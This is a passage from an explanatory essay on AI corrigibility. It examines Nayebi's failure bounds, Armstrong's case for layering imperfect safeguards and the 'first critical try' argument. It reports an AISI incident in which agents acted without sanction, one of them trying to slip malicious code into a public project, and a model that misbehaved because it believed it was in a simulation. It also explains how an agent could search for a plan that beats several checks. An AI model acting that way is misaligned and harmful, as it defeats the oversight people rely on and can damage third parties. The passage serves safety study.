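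The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The weights α₁ to α₅ get smaller down the list, with gaps large enough that, for instance, α₁ exceeds α₃ + ½α₄ + B·α₅. An assistant that waits instead of acting then gains 2α₁ in deference and loses at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2B·α₅ on the other scores, so waiting is always better. Similar comparisons rule out lying and unnecessary impact. A perfect optimiser with the right scores would therefore always be corrigible in this game.

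For an imperfect assistant, Nayebi proves that

P(failure) ≤ (ε_plan + 4·ε_learn) · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

A failure means acting or switching off without approval, lying, or having an avoidable impact, so most failures would be far from catastrophic. The planning error ε_plan is how far the assistant's choices fall short of the best ones. The learning error ε_learn is the largest possible difference, in any situation, between its learned total score and the true total. The three Δs are safety margins for waiting, truthfulness and caution, and each is the least the assistant gains by doing the right thing.

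Suppose *B* is 1, the lowest possible caution score is always 0 or −1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. The margins are then 1, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.001, the chance of failure is at most 1.2%. The bound is linear in the errors, so halving both halves the bound.

The learning error is harder to keep small than this suggests. If each of the five learned scores can be wrong by 0.01, the weighted total can be wrong by 0.2, and the bound is above 100%. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. A score that is right almost everywhere but has one narrow spike, like the proxies Cross and colleagues constructed, doesn't meet that requirement.

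Nayebi extends the result to *T* rounds, during which the assistant can also create other agents with the same five scores. The bound stays linear in the two errors, though the learning error now counts for more, and the margins shrink by an amount ε₀. But the bound also acquires the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1),

where γ is the discount factor. This grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The cause is discounting, as in Tětek and colleagues' theorem.

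The theorem applies only if every margin exceeds ε₀, which is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total score. Nayebi states that suitable weights can achieve this for γ up to 1/3 at best, but his definitions require γ to be below 1/9. The margin for caution is at most α₄, while the largest total score is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are all bigger than the fourth. So ε₀ is more than 8α₄·γ/(1 − γ), which reaches α₄ when γ is 1/9. With γ below 1/9, the extra factor is over 91 for three rounds, over 7,000 for five and over 400 million for ten. For larger values of γ, he suggests clipping the rewards, but he doesn't work out how this would affect the bound.

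So the multi-round guarantee covers only a few rounds unless the errors are extremely small. Nayebi proved that no method can check every possible agent for all time, and he favours repeated checks over short periods. In his proof, a verifier simulates the agent many times and passes it if violations seem to occur in fewer than a quarter of runs. That test would normally pass an agent that fails a tenth of the time. A check for rare catastrophes would need a much stricter threshold and far more runs.

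A corrigible agent also needs an overseer who will correct it. Nayebi shows that an assistant can wait for approval, tell the truth and still do harm if its overseer approves everything. He therefore assumes that people switch the assistant off whenever they should expect harm from what it proposes. This may be realistic for someone who reviews one important request a day, but it is much less realistic for someone who has to approve a thousand grocery orders in a morning.

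### Combining imperfect safeguards

Stuart Armstrong has described why people disagree about whether imperfect safeguards are worth developing. On what he calls the conventional view, alignment is like a dam, and an AI's growing power is like water rising behind it that will find any crack. A second imperfect safeguard adds little on this view, because an AI clever enough to get around one will probably get around both. For example, developers might give an AI a goal that omits part of human well-being and allow it to communicate only by text. If the AI can talk its way out of that restriction, it is free to pursue the faulty goal.

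Armstrong contrasts this with his own approach, concept extrapolation, which aims to carry an AI's goals over safely whenever its abilities or surroundings change. An imperfect method could then be useful, since a method that handles one change may handle the next. Two methods that each fail alone may also work in combination. Suppose that under one moral rule, a benefit to two beings is worth twice the same benefit to one, and under another, a person's happiness is worth ten times a dog's. Neither rule alone is enough to compare two happy people with one dog that is 19 times as happy, but together they favour the people by 20 to 19. Armstrong doesn't claim this approach is sufficient, or even that it works.

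Both views can be right about different failures. Three independent checks may let only one random error in a million through, but an agent trying to get past them can look for a plan that defeats all three. If one plan in a million does so, an agent that considers a million random plans has a 63% chance of finding one. Combining imperfect safeguards therefore works well against accidents but much less well against an agent that searches for their weaknesses. This is another reason to want even rough corrigibility, because a corrigible agent wouldn't search for them.

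### When there may be no second try

People can correct a failure only if they survive it and still have control. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argues that alignment must therefore work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system at a dangerous level of intelligence. The argument has four steps:

1. Above some level of capability, a misaligned system could kill everyone or take control permanently.
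2. Before that point, developers can learn only from weaker systems and from tests in which the system has no real chance of succeeding.
3. A method that works under those conditions may fail when the system is stronger and the opportunity is real.
4. If it does fail, nobody will be able to fix it and try again.

The fourth step follows from the first, so most of the disagreement is about how much people can learn beforehand. Weaker systems can fail in similar ways without doing irreversible harm. AISI reports that its agents' most serious attempts failed, and it has since begun to tighten network access and add monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Redwood Research expects serious hidden misalignment to become plausible well before AI systems are powerful enough for the overall risk to be high. If so, developers may have time to study it. Redwood makes an exception for models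 whose written reasoning stays readable. Such misalignment might become plausible in those models only at very high levels of capability, but Redwood thinks that situation is much safer overall.

Gradual progress doesn't remove the first critical try, but it can make that try more like the one before it. A method that has worked on a slightly weaker system is more likely to work than a method that has worked only on a much weaker system. This helps less if the system behaves well because it can see that misbehaving would fail. A small increase in capability could then give it its first real opportunity to misbehave, and its earlier good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do.

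Developers also have to recognise warnings. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because that justification may be invalid. They add that invalid justifications could make such behaviour harder to monitor. Developers could easily have dismissed Mythos 5's behaviour, for example, on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation.

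The AISI incident was recoverable partly because of luck and other people's caution. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute's security team didn't notice unusual network traffic until 28 July. It stopped every run within about an hour of noticing. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and a maintainer had to spot the danger and refuse the code. AISI concludes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, and that a technical barrier would have been more reliable against a more capable agent.
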